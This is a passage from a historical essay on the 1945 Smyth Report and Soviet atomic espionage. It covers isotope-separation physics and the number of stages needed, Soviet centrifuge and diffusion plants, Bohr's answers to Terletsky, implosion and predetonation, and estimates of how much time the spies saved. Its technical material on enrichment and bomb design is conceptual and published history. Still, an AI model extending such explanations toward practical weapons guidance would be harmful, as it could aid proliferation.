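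Kramish was probably still right that the translators used more than one text, because a book based mainly on the Princeton edition could not have taken the sentence from it. But they could have kept the sentence without noticing that Princeton had dropped it. They may have started from the lithoprint edition and later added the Princeton edition's changes, such as the scientists' full names, or they may have divided the chapters among several people with different copies. A note about the deletion in the Russian edition, or a marked-up copy from the translators' files, would be much stronger evidence that they deliberately compared the texts.

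Kramish also had no Soviet records to check his inference against. Nine years later, *The Soviet Union and the Atom* (Kramish, 1957) still dated the first Soviet chain reaction to 1947, although it took place in December 1946. Kramish was well placed to say what the Russian book contained, but he could only guess how its translators had worked or who had acted on what they found.

His conclusion that the secret was out does not depend on how the translators found the sentence. By the time he wrote, about 30,000 Russian copies had included the sentence. The British government had printed it in 1945, and the American government had printed it again in 1947, apparently because nobody had made sure that every edition omitted it. People who bought the Princeton book did not see the sentence, but the deletion did very little to keep it from the Soviet Union.

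### Whether the warning mattered

No Soviet decision is known to have depended on the sentence. Such a decision would most likely be found in the design of the Urals reactor, where a warning about poisoning could have led engineers to add fuel channels, load more uranium or allow for more powerful control rods. A design paper from 1946 or 1947 with an increased safety margin and a citation of Smyth would settle the matter, but a large margin alone would not, because DuPont had included one without knowing about xenon.

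The Soviets may also have heard of the problem from other sources. Agents had almost a year after the shutdown to report it before the Smyth Report came out. The intelligence that Kurchatov assessed in July 1943, fourteen months before the shutdown, was too early to mention it, as were the 3,000 pages he had studied by September 1944. Soviet officials were interested in the general problem by November 1945, when they asked Bohr about the "slag" that builds up in a reactor. The Russian edition was already in type by the middle of that month, so they could have taken the question from Smyth, from a spy or from their own physicists' calculations.

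If the sentence was the first warning, it could have saved the Soviets time by prompting them to look for a strong absorber before they fixed the design. They would still have had to identify the absorber and work out how much extra uranium they needed. If a spy had already reported the shutdown, the sentence would have been useful mainly as official confirmation that managers could show to engineers. Either would have helped, but nothing in the record shows that the Soviet reactor would have been built differently, or started later, without the sentence.

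## Uranium separation and the questions put to Niels Bohr

The other route to a bomb, separating uranium-235 from natural uranium, needs no reactor, so xenon poisoning is not a problem. By early 1943, long before the Smyth Report, Soviet spies had reported on British plans for separating the isotope. Yet in November 1945, when the report was on sale in English and typeset in Russian, Beria sent a physicist to Copenhagen to ask Niels Bohr how the Americans had done the separation.

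### Why separation takes thousands of stages

Gaseous diffusion needs a gaseous uranium compound, and the only obvious choice is uranium hexafluoride, which has six fluorine atoms for each uranium atom. All natural fluorine atoms have the same mass, so the molecules differ in mass only because of their uranium. A molecule with uranium-235 has a mass of 349 units and one with uranium-238 has 352, less than 1% more.

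At a given temperature both kinds of molecule have the same average kinetic energy, so the lighter ones move slightly faster and get through a porous barrier more often. Smyth gave the most that a single barrier can achieve in his ninth chapter, the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *General Discussion Of The Separation Of Isotopes*:

α = √(352/349) ≈ 1.0043

The ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 therefore rises by 0.43% at best. Natural uranium has one atom of uranium-235 for about every 140 of uranium-238, while uranium enriched to 90% uranium-235 has nine for every one. Reaching that level means raising the ratio by a factor of 1,260.

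A real plant gains even less from each barrier, because the full 0.43% applies only to the first trace of gas that gets through. In the most efficient arrangement, half the gas passes through and goes up to the next stage, while the other half goes back to the stage below. The gain is then about 0.3%. If each stage multiplies the ratio by 1 + ε, the number of stages needed to multiply it by R is

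n = ln R / ln(1 + ε)

With R = 1,260 and ε = 0.003, n is about 2,400. In theory, enriching the uranium to 99% would take about 3,200 stages. In his tenth chapter, *The Separation Of The Uranium Isotopes By Gaseous Diffusion* (Nuclear Weapon Archive), Smyth put the figure at roughly 4,000 and noted that real barriers perform somewhat worse than theory predicts. The first American experiment achieved a gain of only 0.14%. At that rate, reaching 99% would take about 6,800 stages, so the quality of the barrier largely determines the size of the plant.

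The plant also has to pump the same gas many times. Smyth wrote that the first stage might have to handle 100,000 times the volume of gas that came out at the top. The plant would need thousands of pumps and many acres of barrier.

### What Smyth wrote about the four methods

Smyth wrote that a diffusion barrier needed billions of holes, almost none much wider than a hundredth of a micron (a hundred-thousandth of a millimeter). The holes could not clog or corrode, and the material had to withstand atmospheric pressure on one side and be suitable for mass production. He described an early barrier, made by etching a thin sheet of silver-zinc alloy with acid, as too weak and too easily corroded. For the barrier the Americans used, he named the chemist who supervised its development and several companies that contributed, but not the material. The Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion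 Plant* calls the choice of barrier the most fundamental of the practical problems, so Smyth had left out the most important detail.

In electromagnetic separation, all the uranium ions enter the magnetic field with the same kinetic energy, and the heavier ones follow a semicircle about 0.6% wider. If the semicircle is two meters across, the two kinds land about 13 millimeters apart, and a well-placed collector catches only one of them. One pass can separate them almost completely, but an ordinary laboratory instrument handled less than a microgram an hour, so a kilogram would take more than 100,000 years.

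American officials had at first ruled out electromagnetic separation for large-scale use. In the fall of 1941, Ernest Lawrence of the University of California and Smyth suggested that it could work, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Electromagnetic Separation Of Uranium Isotopes*, the eleventh chapter of the Smyth Report. The Americans later built a huge electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge.

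The Americans also built a thermal diffusion plant, which used a temperature difference to make the two kinds of molecule drift apart. It enriched uranium slightly before other plants enriched it further. They also tried centrifuges, which spin the gas so that the heavier molecules collect near the outer wall. Smyth explained that centrifuges appealed to physicists because their separating power depends on the difference between the two masses, while diffusion depends on the square root of their ratio, which is very close to 1 for heavy atoms. A pilot plant worked about as well as theory predicted, but the project closed it and stopped work on the method.

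A Soviet planner could learn from the Smyth Report which uranium separation methods the Americans had built on a large scale and which they had given up. The report came out too early to show which method was best. According to the Department of Energy, the gaseous diffusion plant produced far more in the fall of 1945 than its designers had predicted, and gaseous diffusion became the only method the United States used during the Cold War.

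### Kurchatov's memorandum of 7 March 1943

Soviet physicists had expected centrifuges to work much better than diffusion. In a memorandum to Pervukhin, Kurchatov called the material on separation the most valuable part of the intelligence. The British regarded diffusion through a membrane with fine holes as the only rational method, but most of Kurchatov's colleagues thought it practically useless for heavy elements, and their program had at first included only the centrifuge. Gudin (2025), a physicist in Yekaterinburg who has studied his institute's part in the project, quotes the memorandum at length in a Russian-language lecture on the city, then called Sverdlovsk.

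The centrifuge was the work of Fritz Lange, a physicist who had left Nazi Germany in 1933 and become a Soviet citizen. Before the invasion, he and Maslov had submitted a design that leading academicians received well, according to the Wilson Center's note on Lange and Maslov's *Thermocirculation centrifuge* (1941). But by the spring of 1943 Lange had no staff, and on 1 April Kurchatov (1943) asked Pervukhin to release one of Lange's former colleagues, Veniamin Kelman, then a junior lieutenant in Uzbekistan.

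Kurchatov responded to the British preference by adding diffusion to the program without dropping the centrifuge. His plan for the second half of 1943 was to produce a few milligrams of uranium-235 with the centrifuge and to carry out the experiments and calculations needed to design a diffusion machine. Isaak Kikoin, who was in charge of separation, reported in September that work on diffusion had stopped while he was away because the physicist responsible was busy with the centrifuge.

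The centrifuge weighed about a ton and came from an aircraft factory in Ufa. Kikoin complained that Lange had misled the project about his progress. Lange had not tested any model, and nobody had checked the vacuum seals even with the machine standing still. Kikoin's team improved the bearings and lubrication and installed the centrifuge in a basement in Sverdlovsk. By the spring of 1944, they could not get the gas to circulate steadily, and their measurements of enrichment looked random.

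In September 1945 Kikoin told the Technical Council that his team had given up on an industrial centrifuge. He called the method complicated and temperamental, and expected only about 0.01 grams a day from each meter of centrifuge. At that rate, producing ten kilograms in a year would have taken about 2.7 kilometers of centrifuges running continuously.

The intelligence thus made the Soviets take diffusion seriously, and about two years of poor results turned them against the centrifuge. Smyth's account of the American choice could have reassured Kikoin, but it appeared only about a month before he spoke. The spies had provided information on this problem more than two years before Smyth, and in more detail. In July 1944 Kikoin reviewed a batch of intelligence papers on diffusion and wrote that his group had reached similar conclusions, but he called one calculation very ingenious and thought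 it useful for designing a machine. He valued another paper most, because it gave an idea of how a whole plant would work.

Soviet physicists were eventually proved right about the centrifuge. Kikoin returned to it in 1954, and an experimental plant in 1958 used at most a twentieth of the energy that diffusion needed for the same amount of separation. In an English summary of his research, *The first stage of the USSR atomic project and uranium enrichment in the Urals*, Gudin points out that the designers of Soviet diffusion machines could rely on American and British work, while the developers of the later centrifuges could not. Following the foreign example probably still made sense in 1945, because the Soviets needed a method that worked and Lange's centrifuge did not.

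### Building the Soviet diffusion plant

Kikoin's group began studying uranium hexafluoride only at the end of 1943, when the Radium Institute made the first 100 grams for them. They measured its vapor pressure, viscosity and other properties, and found that the gas attacked metal surfaces, reacted with the slightest moisture and left solid deposits on their equipment. Danil Simonenko, a member of the group, recalled that they had not imagined how many difficulties this would cause.

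The first Soviet barriers were sheets of copper foil that a mechanic, Ivan Polyakov, had pierced with a fine needle. In 1944 he built a machine to do this automatically. But even a hole a hundredth of a millimeter wide is a thousand times wider than the limit Smyth later published, and the group soon gave up the method. They turned to flat plates, made by packing a fine powder into a mold on a vibrating stand and baking it until the grains stuck together. They tested the first plates at the end of 1945, and early in 1946 the plates won the project's secret competition among six approaches. For secrecy, workers called them "cards", since they were about the size of playing cards.

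The Russian edition came out during this competition. Its readers could check their barriers against Smyth's requirements, but they had to find the right powder and baking process by experiment.

In 1945, Kikoin had chosen a site for the plant in the Urals, about 60 kilometers from Sverdlovsk. The plant, called D-1, ran badly from the start. It had more than 5,500 compressors, and for a long time workers had to replace broken ones around the clock. Engineers did not find out why the bearings kept failing until 1949. The bearings were too precise, and the manufacturers had fitted them badly in the motor housings.

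At first the plant could enrich uranium to only 40%. Theorists calculated in 1948 that it could never reach 90% as designed and needed about 1,000 more stages. Engineers replaced 896 machines with 1,696 smaller ones that lost less gas to corrosion. In November 1949 the plant reached 75%, though it produced very little.

Meanwhile, the Soviets used electromagnetic separation to enrich the uranium further. Lev Artsimovich's group in Moscow ran an experimental machine day and night for a month and turned some of the 40% uranium into 400 grams of 92 to 98% uranium-235. A separate electromagnetic plant in the northern Urals later enriched the 75% product to 90%. D-1 reached 90% at its planned output in 1950, after the engineers replaced the motors on the older machines, treated every internal surface against corrosion, and improved the cooling and the supply of dry air. Other accounts date the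 first highly enriched uranium to 1951, perhaps because they exclude small early batches.

By Gudin's dates, the Soviets took about five years to get from choosing a site for their diffusion plant to running it properly. The Americans authorized theirs in January 1943, and by the fall of 1945 it was producing more than they expected. Although the Soviets knew from the beginning that diffusion would work, trouble with bearings, corrosion and missing stages put them well behind the American pace. Smyth's account was too general to help them fix these problems.

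### Terletsky's visits to Copenhagen

Bohr had spent the end of the war at Los Alamos and left the United States in June 1945. He favored international control of atomic weapons and free exchange of scientific information. *Beria's Cover Memo to Stalin on Niels Bohr* (1945) described him as "progressive-minded" and gave this as a reason for approaching him. A small group that included Terletsky, an intelligence colonel named Vasilevsky, and an interpreter went to Denmark under the pretext of looking for Soviet scientific equipment that the Germans had taken.

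Terletsky visited Bohr's institute on 14 and 16 November. Alexei Kojevnikov, a historian who interviewed Terletsky in the winter of 1992–93, describes the preparations in the Federation of American Scientists' *Atomic Spies?* (1994). Four leading atomic physicists lectured Terletsky for an hour and a half and wrote a list of questions for him to memorize. He knew almost nothing about the Soviet project, so Beria could safely send him abroad.

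According to Thomas Powers, who reviewed the evidence in The New York Review of Books in 1994, Bohr had told Danish and British intelligence about the approach in advance, his son Aage stayed in the room, and another son listened next door. Terletsky said he was asking on behalf of Pyotr Kapitsa, an old friend of Bohr's, and brought a letter from Kapitsa.

Afterward, Terletsky and the interpreter went to the Soviet embassy and wrote down what they could remember. The surviving record, *The Interrogation of Niels Bohr* (1945), is therefore a reconstruction in Russian of a conversation held through an interpreter. It is good evidence of the subjects they discussed but less reliable on exact wording.

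### Bohr's answers compared with the report

Terletsky brought back answers to 22 questions. The table compares seven of the topics with what Smyth had published.

| Question | Bohr's answer | Smyth Report |
|---|---|---|
| Which method produced large amounts of uranium-235? | Diffusion and the mass-spectrographic (electromagnetic) method, both known before the war | Has a chapter on each |
| Did the Americans combine the two? | Yes, and he thought the combination most effective | Explains that one plant can feed another |
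| Would a machine with many stages run stably? | Yes, American ones were running, and Gustav Hertz had separated neon this way before the war | Cites Hertz's neon work and describes the American plant |
| How can one compensate for the space charge of an ion beam? | Leave a little gas in the vacuum chamber | Lists space charge as a limit on the method and adds that the limits were "not insuperable" |
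| How many neutrons does each fission release? | More than two, but he would give no exact figure | Gives the range known in 1940, between one and three |
| Did any reactor use heavy water? | All working American reactors used graphite | Describes a small American heavy-water reactor |
| How often do uranium and plutonium nuclei split spontaneously? | Too rarely to matter in calculations | Leaves out the trouble this caused at Los Alamos |

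Bohr's answers to the first three questions added almost nothing to the Smyth Report. He even cited Hertz's neon experiment, as Smyth had. Hertz was by then one of the German specialists working on separation in the Soviet Union, so the Soviets could have asked him.

The space-charge question was more technical. Positive ions in a dense beam repel each other and spread out, which spoils the separation. If a little gas remains in the chamber, the beam knocks electrons off the gas atoms, and these electrons cancel much of the beam's charge. Bohr's answer was more specific than the passage in Smyth's ninth chapter, but a group building powerful ion beams would probably have noticed the effect anyway, because no pump removes all the gas. Artsimovich, who led this work, was an expert in electron optics.

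Bohr told the Soviets less about neutrons than they could read in prewar journals, and insisted that the exact number of neutrons did not matter. Wellerstein (2012), in *What Bohr told Beria*, points out that calculating critical mass requires it, and takes the answer as a clear sign that Bohr was not cooperating. Bohr was wrong about heavy water, and could have found the correct information in Smyth's book.

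Bohr's answer about spontaneous fission could have misled a bomb designer. The question concerned plutonium-240, whose spontaneous fissions had forced Los Alamos to abandon the plutonium gun in 1944. The Smyth Report had a gap on this subject, and Bohr's answer did not fill it. He may not have known the details, or he may have chosen not to share them.

Terletsky also asked about compression in the bomb and about the buildup of "slag" in reactors, by which he probably meant poisoning. Bohr's answers to both questions were confused or evasive.

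The questions are an imperfect guide to what the Soviets did not know. Some concerned real gaps in their knowledge, but the scientists who wrote them already knew the answers to others. Questions with known answers are a good way to test whether a source is telling the truth.

### Whether Bohr told the Soviets anything new

Kurchatov (1945), in *Kurchatov's Evaluation of Niels Bohr's Questioning*, divided the questions into two groups, one on the main directions of the work and the other on physical data and constants. He reported definite answers to the first group but did not say how well Bohr had answered the second. Kikoin had asked about methods of producing uranium-235, and Kurchatov wrote that Bohr's "categorical answer" had "completely satisfied" him. Kurchatov did not mention that Smyth had already answered Kikoin's question.

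Terletsky's mission became controversial in 1994, when Pavel Sudoplatov, who had run Department S, published his memoirs with his son and two American writers, Jerrold and Leona Schecter. In Sudoplatov's version, the Soviets could not get their first reactor to work in the spring of 1946, so they sent Terletsky to Bohr, who pointed to a place on a drawing and said, "That's the trouble spot."

This is impossible because Terletsky visited Bohr in November 1945 and, according to Kojevnikov, the Soviets did not finish even the reactor building until June 1946. Terletsky's account also does not mention a drawing. The Schecters defended the story by citing Kurchatov's favorable evaluation and a reward that Vasilevsky received, but these show only that officials called the mission a success.

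The historian Zoltán Cora makes a more moderate case in *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during World War II*. He argues that Bohr supplied missing information, including enrichment ratios and the type of moderator the reactor needed, and he also relies on Kurchatov's evaluation. But the only enrichment ratio in the record is hypothetical. Bohr said that if diffusion increased the uranium-235 content five times, the electromagnetic method would work five times faster. Smyth had published a better figure: the American diffusion plant aimed for about ten times the natural concentration. Kurchatov had been working on a graphite-moderated reactor since 1943.

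Wellerstein, Powers and the Russian historian Yuri Smirnov all conclude that Bohr disclosed nothing new, and his answers largely support them. Accounts of Terletsky's own view conflict. Kojevnikov reports that he came to the same conclusion after reading the Smyth Report and learning more about Soviet work, but Powers says he died still believing he had pulled off an intelligence coup. The recorded answers are better evidence of what Bohr disclosed than Terletsky's opinion is.

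At the end of the conversations, Bohr gave Terletsky a copy of the Smyth Report. According to Kojevnikov, the book was apparently new to the Soviets, but it can only have been new to Terletsky and others like him, because the Russian edition was already typeset.

Wellerstein suspects that Kurchatov praised the mission to keep Beria happy with the people involved. This could explain the tone of the evaluation, but Kurchatov was specific about what he valued. He singled out the answer on separation and a remark about how effectively a bomb uses uranium, which he called important and wanted three theorists to analyze. He did not claim that the numerical answers had satisfied anybody. Kikoin may really have been pleased. He was about to commit to an enormous diffusion plant, and a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos had just told him that the American one worked. Wellerstein writes that the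 answer was significant only to someone who distrusted the Smyth Report, and the Soviets had good reason to distrust it.

### How open and secret sources confirmed each other

Khariton recalled that Kurchatov had wondered whether the stolen papers had been invented to mislead Soviet scientists. The Smyth Report could ease that doubt where it matched the papers, even if it added no new facts.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how. Suppose Kikoin thought the odds were 4 to 1 that the stolen papers on diffusion were genuine. Suppose he also thought that an official American book would describe a diffusion plant with a probability of 90% if they were genuine, but only 30% if they were not. When the book did describe one, the odds would rise to

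4 × (0.9 / 0.3) = 12 to 1

His confidence would rise from 80% to about 92%, although he had learned no new details about diffusion. If he thought the American government had planted the papers and written the book to match, agreement would be just as likely either way, so the fraction would be 1 and the odds would stay at 4 to 1.

The order in which the sources arrived made their agreement more convincing. The first papers on diffusion reached Moscow more than two years before Smyth's book, so a forger could not have copied them from it. A deception by the American or British government would have had to begin by early 1943 and continue in a book that thousands of American scientists would soon read, including many who had worked in the plants it described.

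Bohr was a useful third source because he was not an American official and seemed unlikely to lie for one. If his answer had been independent of the others, the same calculation would raise the odds to 36 to 1, or about 97%. But it was only partly independent. Although he had attended theoretical meetings on the bomb, he told Terletsky that he had never seen a plant, and he had a copy of the Smyth Report to give away. To the extent that he was repeating the report, his answer gave Kikoin no new evidence.

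By confirming some parts of the stolen papers, the Smyth Report could also make them more valuable on subjects that its censors had kept out of print. Someone who checked ten statements in the papers against the book and found them all correct would have more reason to trust an eleventh that the book did not mention, such as a detail of plant design. A project that trusted its papers could also spend less time testing alternatives.

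No known Soviet document compares the stolen papers with the Smyth Report line by line, so it is unclear how much the report increased anyone's confidence. Kurchatov's evaluation is the best evidence that his colleagues wanted this kind of reassurance. It shows that the head of the Soviet diffusion program still thought the answer was worth hearing from Bohr three months after the Americans had published it.

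## Bomb design: what the report withheld and spies supplied

Kikoin could compare the stolen papers on gaseous diffusion with Smyth's book. Khariton had much less to compare when designing the bomb, because the censors had cut the Los Alamos chapter heavily. For bomb design, the Soviets relied on spies and their own experiments.

### What chapter XII explained

In chapter XII Smyth set out the bomb designer's problem as physicists understood it in April 1943. A few stray neutrons are always present, so a chain reaction starts almost as soon as a piece of uranium-235 or plutonium exceeds the critical size. A bomb therefore has to keep its material below that size until the moment of use and then bring it together very quickly. The energy released pushes the material apart, and the reaction stops once too many neutrons can escape. The bomb's efficiency is the share of the material that fissions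 before this happens, and the tamper around the core increases it.

Smyth also described the failure that designers call predetonation, in which a stray neutron starts the reaction while the pieces are still coming together, and the bomb blows itself apart early and wastes nearly all its material. He wrote that designers had to bring the pieces together as fast as possible and keep stray neutrons to a minimum, and that the obvious method was to shoot one piece at the other from a gun.

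Khariton probably learned nothing from the critical mass quoted in the Smyth Report, a 1941 American estimate of between 2 and 100 kilograms. His and Zeldovich's own estimate of ten kilograms was more useful.

### Why plutonium needed implosion

A gun is fast enough for uranium-235, which emits few neutrons of its own, but too slow for plutonium from a reactor, because the plutonium-240 in it emits too many. Chemists can't remove the plutonium-240, because it is the same element as the rest. Separating it by mass would be even harder than separating uranium, since the two plutonium isotopes differ in mass by only one part in 240.

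That left the Americans with the other half of Smyth's advice, to bring the material together faster. In implosion the material travels a much shorter distance than it would in a gun. The pressure also makes the metal denser, so a neutron on its way out passes more nuclei that it could split, and an amount of plutonium that was safely below critical becomes more than critical.

Smyth's chapter left out both the problem and the solution. It mentioned the gun as a method for plutonium as well as uranium, although Los Alamos had abandoned the plutonium gun in July 1944. A Soviet team relying only on the report might have spent a long time designing such a gun. It could have discovered the mistake only by measuring plutonium made in a reactor, and the first Soviet reactor didn't start until December 1946.

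The gun method still suited uranium-235. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History interview, Holloway says the first Soviet bomb would have been a uranium gun if the enriched uranium had been ready earlier. But the separation plants were late, so in 1949 the Soviets had no fuel for the kind of bomb that Smyth's chapter pointed toward.

### What Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass passed on

The three spies at Los Alamos had very different jobs, and the information they could give differed accordingly.

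Fuchs worked on the theory of gaseous diffusion in New York before he moved to Los Alamos in August 1944, where he stayed until June 1946. The US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951) concluded that nobody had withheld anything from him about the laboratory's wartime work. He met Harry Gold, an American chemist who carried messages for Soviet intelligence, three times in 1945:

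- In February he reported on the work on implosion and on the neutrons that plutonium gives off. Holloway calls the information about these neutrons "totally new" to the Soviets, who had no plutonium to measure.
- In June he described the bomb that the laboratory was about to test. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), which summarizes Holloway's research, Fuchs's material included a sketch of the bomb with its components and important dimensions.
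- In September he reported how fast the United States was producing uranium-235 and plutonium, and what ideas it had for better bombs, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*. Smyth had refused to publish the production rate a month earlier.

Hall was 19 when he approached the Soviets in October 1944, while on leave in New York. He gave them a report on the laboratory and its scientists, and later sent information on implosion through couriers. Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that Hall did not use Gold as a courier, so Gold's confession in 1950 was no help in convicting him. The FBI had a good idea of what Hall had done but could not prove it in court, and he was never charged.

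Greenglass helped make molds for the explosive part of the bomb. In June 1945 he gave sketches and descriptions of this work to Gold, who met Fuchs on the same trip west. Greenglass also passed on a diagram of the whole bomb with a written explanation. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy thought this looked like the most damaging single act by any of the spies but probably wasn't. A Soviet official once asked him for a formula connected with the explosives, but he didn't know enough science to supply it. When Gold later offered to visit Greenglass again, Gold's Soviet superior said it wasn't worth the trouble.

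Greenglass was probably more useful as a check on Fuchs, and Hall was a better one, because he was a physicist, reported through other couriers and had no known contact with Fuchs as a spy. If Hall and Fuchs gave the same account of implosion, Soviet officials had good reason to believe it, even though they could not confirm it from the Smyth Report.

Oscar Seborer may have been another source. *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project* (The Moscow Times, 2019) reports that the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified him as a fourth spy in 2019. A member of his group told an informant that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb". This claim is secondhand and vague, and the historians were still waiting for files that might show what his work had been.

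### The description that reached Beria

By the summer of 1945 the Soviets knew that a test was coming. Holloway describes a document for Beria, based on several agents' reports, that predicted a plutonium device would explode on 10 July with the force of 5,000 tons of TNT. The Americans tested a plutonium bomb on 16 July, and it was about four times as powerful as predicted. Los Alamos scientists themselves had disagreed widely about the yield.

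On 18 October 1945 Vsevolod Merkulov, the head of state security, sent Beria a description of the plutonium bomb that covered each main component and explained how they fitted together. Khariton had already seen some of the material. Higgins reports in *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb* that sketches began to reach Khariton shortly before the July test.

Merkulov's document came two months after the Smyth Report and about a month before the Russian edition was typeset. The project's leaders had the description of the bomb that Smyth's chapter left out before most Soviet engineers could read the chapter in Russian. Terletsky got an evasive answer when he asked Bohr about compression that November, but the question came from people who already knew that compression mattered.

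Implosion remained an official secret until March 1951, when Greenglass described it in open court at the trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, more than five years after Beria received a description of it. The censors had failed to keep it from the Soviet Union, but until then they had succeeded in keeping it from the American public and from every other country without a spy at Los Alamos.

### The decision to copy the American bomb

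The few Soviet physicists who saw the American design argued about whether to use it instead of their own. Khariton told Higgins that the explosions in New Mexico and Japan ended the argument, and that worsening relations with the United States were another reason to copy the design. Khariton and Kurchatov decided to copy it.

Pyotr Kapitsa, a member of the Special Committee, disagreed. He complained to Stalin in November 1945 that the project was "merely trying everything the Americans did, instead of finding our own way", and that the American way was long and expensive. Higgins takes this as opposition to copying the bomb. It is at least as plausible that Kapitsa was complaining about the whole program, including the reactors and separation plants, and he could have learned from the Smyth Report how long and expensive those had been. He soon left the project.

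Khariton and Smirnov later defended the decision, writing that at a time of such tension any other choice would have been "intolerable and simply flippant", in Shamberg's translation. Stalin and his aides also did not fully trust Soviet scientists to produce an original design, and the scientists knew what might happen to them if the first test failed. In a popular story, Beria drew up a list of who would be shot and who would go to prison. Holloway doubts that the list existed, since nobody has found it, but thinks the story shows how the scientists saw their position.

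Beria still wanted reassurance after the bomb went off in 1949. He asked Mikhail Meshcheryakov, a physicist at the test site, whether it had looked like an American explosion. Meshcheryakov could answer because the United States had invited him to watch its tests at Bikini Atoll in 1946.

### Checking the design

The designers were copying the American bomb, but they could not build it straight from the drawings. Khariton said they had sketches but not all the calculations, and had to repeat the Americans' work to make sure the material wasn't disinformation. According to Shamberg, the intelligence also lacked an explanation of how to detonate the bomb.

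In April 1946 the government created a weapons laboratory for this work, KB-11, which took over a small munitions factory and the grounds of a former monastery at Sarov, about 400 kilometers from Moscow. A decree that June ordered two bombs, one using plutonium and the other uranium-235, and required experimental models by 1 September 1947. The laboratories began work only in the spring of 1947. Although KB-11 had a tested design to follow, a new decree in February 1948 postponed the plutonium bomb's deadline by 18 months, to 1 March 1949, and blamed unforeseen scientific and engineering difficulties for the delay.

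Secrecy made the checking more thorough. Most of the designers did not know that an American prototype existed, so they couldn't justify a component by saying the Americans had used it. They received general instructions and had to show by calculation and experiment that each part would work. Many learned that they had been following an American design only in the 1990s, when intelligence veterans and physicists were quarreling over credit for the bomb.

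Meanwhile, KB-11 continued to develop a Soviet alternative. Experiments on it began in the spring of 1948, and the following year Altshuler, Zeldovich and two colleagues reported that it was clearly better than the American design. The new bomb, tested in 1951, weighed about half as much as the copy and was twice as powerful. Khariton and Smirnov acknowledged that the designers had to slow down work on the better bomb to finish the copy first.

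### How much time the spies saved

Estimates of the time saved range from months to a decade, partly because they count different things.

| Source | Time saved | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | At least 18 months | Four men: Fuchs, Greenglass, Allan Nunn May and Bruno Pontecorvo |
| Fuchs's former colleagues, as William Laurence reported | At least a year | Fuchs alone |
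| Laurence himself | 3 to 10 years | Fuchs alone |
| Khariton, in Higgins | Two or three years | The stolen American plans |
| Publications that Shamberg cites | A year | Use of the American bomb design |
| Kovalchuk and colleagues | About a year | All intelligence |
| Holloway, as the Carnegie Corporation of New York summarizes him | Months or even years | All stolen secrets |

Of these sources, only the congressional committee explains its figure in any detail. It supposed that the United States had known early in the war what the Soviet Union had learned from spies by the end of 1945, and judged that the American project would then have been at least 18 months further ahead by 1951. In uranium separation, for example, the Soviets could concentrate on gaseous diffusion from the start.

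This reasoning assumes that the same information would have saved both countries the same amount of time. The committee had no Soviet records, so it could not know that its example was a poor one. The Soviet diffusion plant was years late, and the first Soviet bomb did not use uranium-235. The committee also left out Hall, whom the FBI had questioned only the month before. It included Pontecorvo, a physicist who had worked on reactors in Canada and disappeared into the Soviet Union in 1950, but admitted that he might not have passed anything on before he left.

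Khariton was in a much better position to judge, because he ran the laboratory that copied the bomb. His estimate that the spies saved two or three years is also more believable because it reduced his own credit. But he gave the figure in an interview more than 40 years later and did not explain how he had reached it.

The Soviets tested their own, better design in 1951, about two years after the copy, which offers a rough way to check his claim. If the designers had worked only on their own design, they might have tested it around then. That date could be too late, because giving priority to the copy delayed their own bomb. It could also be too early, because building the copy taught them a great deal that they used in their own design.

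A better design could bring the test forward only if there was plutonium to put in it. By Shamberg's account, KB-11 had solved all its design problems by January 1949, and the plutonium works did not have enough for one bomb until the end of June. The design was therefore about five months early. Suppose the designers would have needed d more months without the American drawings. If d is more than five, the test would have been late by about

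d − 5 months

Without the spies' help, a design delay of five months or less would not have delayed the test. The year that Shamberg reports they saved on the design would therefore have brought the test forward by about seven months. The true figure could be closer to a year, because the designers went on testing components until August and may have needed that time. To bring the test forward by two or three years, the spies would have had to speed up plutonium production as well.

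Wellerstein thinks it is very difficult to estimate the time saved, because the Soviets redid the work themselves. He also points out that most of the work in making a bomb is producing the uranium-235 or plutonium, most of which the Soviets had to work out for themselves, with some help from spies.

None of these estimates subtracts what the Soviets could have learned from the Smyth Report. This matters little for the year saved on bomb design, nearly all of which can be credited to the spies, because Smyth published nothing useful about implosion. It matters more for the broader estimates, which include reactors and uranium separation. Smyth and the spies both covered those subjects, so the book may have saved some of the time credited to espionage, or would have saved it if there had been no spies.

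May, a British physicist who gave the Soviets samples of uranium in 1945, defended himself in his confession by saying that most of the information he had passed on was published soon afterward or was about to be. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did not believe him, because he had had access to far more than anyone had published even by 1951. His access showed only what he could have given away, but the committee assumed that he had told the Soviets nearly everything and called the assumption prudent.

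## American criticism of the report, 1945 to 1952

In the autumn of 1945, more than four years before British police arrested Fuchs, Americans began to complain that the government had said too much about the bomb. The Smyth Report was by far the largest disclosure they knew of. Over the next seven years, critics complained that it revealed technical facts, which methods had worked, and where the plants were. These complaints need to be checked separately, because a fact that would help an engineer build a reactor would not help someone plan an air raid on one.

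### Scientists against the May-Johnson bill

In October 1945 Congress was considering the May-Johnson bill, which would have given a new commission sweeping powers over atomic energy. Groves, Bush and Conant testified that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic power, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Many scientists in Chicago and at Oak Ridge objected. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the bill stalled in the Senate because parts of it looked like a way for the military to keep its influence.

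Szilard, one of the bill's most active opponents, also attacked the Smyth Report that autumn for giving away too much. This was consistent with his prewar efforts to keep fission research out of print, but he had reasons to discredit Groves too. The two men detested each other, and Groves had tried to have Szilard interned in 1942. The report made Groves look inconsistent, because he was threatening scientists with the Espionage Act for talking about their work just after releasing a book about it. Szilard was fighting new restrictions on scientists, so he probably wanted to discredit Groves as a judge of secrecy more than he wanted the book withdrawn.

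The Atomic Scientists of Chicago made a similar point without the personal quarrel. In a statement quoted in Time's *International Heads Up*, they said the greatest secret of the bomb had been "the fact that it was possible to develop it successfully", and that the Smyth Report had revealed the most essential secrets. Scientists at the time feared that a policy based on illusions of secrecy would destroy free research. If the important secrets were already out, strict controls would protect little and do much harm. The Chicago group therefore had a motive to exaggerate how much the report had revealed.

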